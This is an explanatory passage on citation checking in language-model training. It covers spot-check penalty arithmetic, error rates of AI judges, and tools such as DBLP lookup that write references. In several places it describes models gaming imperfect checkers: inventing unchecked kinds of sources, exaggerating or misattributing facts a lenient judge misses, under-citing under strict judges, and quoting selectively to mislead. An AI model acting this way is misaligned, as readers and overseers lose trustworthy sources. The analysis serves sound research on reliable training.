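Checking every citation is expensive, so a developer might check only a random sample. Suppose each citation earns 0.2 points, each fabrication that the checker catches costs 1 point, and the model is right about 30% of its references. The average gain from adding a citation is then

0.2 − 0.7 × share checked

This falls to zero when the share is 0.2/0.7. Citing stops paying once the developer checks more than about 29% of citations.

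| Share of citations checked | Average gain, model right 30% of the time | Average gain, model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 29% | About 0 | 0.17 |
| 50% | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| 100% | −0.50 | 0.10 |

A larger penalty can make up for less checking. A developer who checks only 10% of citations would need a penalty of about 2.9 points for this model's guesses to lower its expected score.

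Even checking every citation isn't enough if the penalty is too small. With a 1-point penalty, citing still raises the expected score of any model that is right more than 80% of the time, so nearly a fifth of its citations could be invented. Raising that threshold to 95% would require a 4-point penalty.

The sample also has to be unpredictable. If the checker looked up only journal articles, the model could learn to invent books.

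### When the checker is wrong

This calculation assumes a checker that never makes mistakes. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI judges on one long report that covered 25 topics, from calculus to Antarctic penguins. The researchers had planted errors in about 60% of its claims. For each of the report's 624 pairs of a claim and a source, each judge decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim, making 1,248 decisions in total. Six AI models, including two of the judges, proposed labels for the answer key. A human then reviewed every label and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed.

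On average, the judges rejected about 86% of claims with the subtlest planted errors, such as a half-truth or a wrong attribution, and nearly all claims altered to state the opposite of the truth. But they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that their sources supported.

The next table compares the two judges at the ends of that range. The share of unsupported claims each judge accepts is calculated from its published scores. The last two columns use the rewards from the example above, assuming every citation is checked and each one the judge rejects loses 1 point.

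| Judge | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted | Average gain, supported claim | Average gain, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18% | About 14% | 0.02 | −0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47% | About 2% | −0.27 | −0.78 |

With the stricter judge, even a model whose citations were all sound would lose points by citing. It would score higher if it cited nothing, or kept its claims so close to the source's wording that the judge couldn't reject them. Leung and colleagues also expect training with strict judges to produce models that hedge too much or cite too little, though they didn't train any models to test this.

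*Honesty Is a Race* cites a mathematical model in which an unreliable checker reverses learning only if it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Neither judge comes close to that. Both score supported citations higher than unsupported ones, but if a model can also leave out the citation, supported ones must score above zero to be worth including. A smaller penalty would achieve this. With GPT-OSS-120B, any penalty between about 0.21 and 0.42 points would give supported citations a positive score and unsupported ones a negative score.

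A lenient judge distorts training differently, because training then rewards the errors the judge misses. In this benchmark, those were mostly subtle. A model trained against such a judge might stop inventing facts outright but still exaggerate or credit the wrong person, and readers are also less likely to notice those errors.

These rates come from one deliberately difficult report, in which only about 115 claims had support, so they may not hold for ordinary answers. Paying more for a judge didn't reliably help. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the differences between judges on factual support were small enough to be due to chance.

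A judge that can't look up the sources is much worse. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), three AI judges that couldn't see the citation records rated how verifiable medical answers were. They agreed with one another no better than chance and gave similar scores to all three systems they compared. The paper concludes that they were judging whether an answer looked well referenced.

Checkers that rely on databases make a different kind of error. They can treat a real work as invented if the database doesn't list it. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* argues that a database's coverage determines the hallucination rates that researchers report. Goyal's checker failed to recognize about 8% of real references. When such a checker provides the reward in training, it penalizes the model for citing obscure work, which may have added to the drift towards famous papers.

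*L-MARS* (2025) describes a legal research system and counts every link that won't load as a failure, so a real page on a slow server fails too. When a human labelled 65 of the system's claims, agreement with the automatic checker fell below the minimum the researchers had set in advance.

### Letting software write the reference

A model that has just found the right paper can still garble its details. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) describes a system in which the model searches DBLP, a database of more than 6 million computer science publications, and gives a program the code of the record to cite. The program fetches that record from DBLP and saves it directly to the user's bibliography file, so the model doesn't write the reference.

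Szeider tested this with 104 vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and ran the test three times with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Set-up | Everything correct | Details missing | Details wrong | Wrong paper | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, model writes the reference | 28.2% | 16.4% | 6.7% | 18.6% | 30.1% |
| DBLP search, model writes the reference | 47.1% | 36.5% | 0% | 15.1% | 1.3% |
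| DBLP search, software writes the reference | 82.7% | 0% | 0% | 15.7% | 1.6% |

With web search, the model sometimes "corrected" unfamiliar names, turning Ma'mon Abu Hammad into Manal Abu Hammad. These errors disappeared when the model could search DBLP, even when it still wrote the reference itself. The software stopped the model from leaving out page numbers and identifiers. All 104 papers came from DBLP, so the test favours a system that searches there. A field without such a complete database would probably see a smaller gain.

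Software can copy only what a database contains. Google Scholar already lists some invented papers, and a program would copy those records just as it would copy real ones.

The share of wrong papers stayed between 15% and 19% in all three set-ups. Szeider attributes this to descriptions that fit several papers, and suggests the system could ask the user which one they meant. But when the model adds a citation to its own answer, the user may not have a particular paper in mind.

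*ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a model trained to make that choice. Given a passage from a published paper with its citation removed, the model searches Semantic Scholar, a scholarly database, and must pick one of the results, so it can't cite a paper that the database doesn't list. Training rewards it only for picking the paper that was originally cited. This is a better goal than merely citing a paper that exists, but it is imperfect because human authors also cite papers that don't support their claims. The model also gets no reward for picking a different paper, even though that paper might support the passage just as well.

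Each of these designs limits what the model can write as a reference, but not what it can claim. A program could copy the record of Dahl's article on fennel tea without error, and the model could still cite it for a claim about migraine. Szeider's test didn't examine claims, so it couldn't detect this. Requiring an exact quotation, as GopherCite did, would give the reader more to check the claim against. But the model could quote Dahl word for word, with a sentence such as "Side effects were rare", and the reader wouldn't learn that the patients had stomach cramps.
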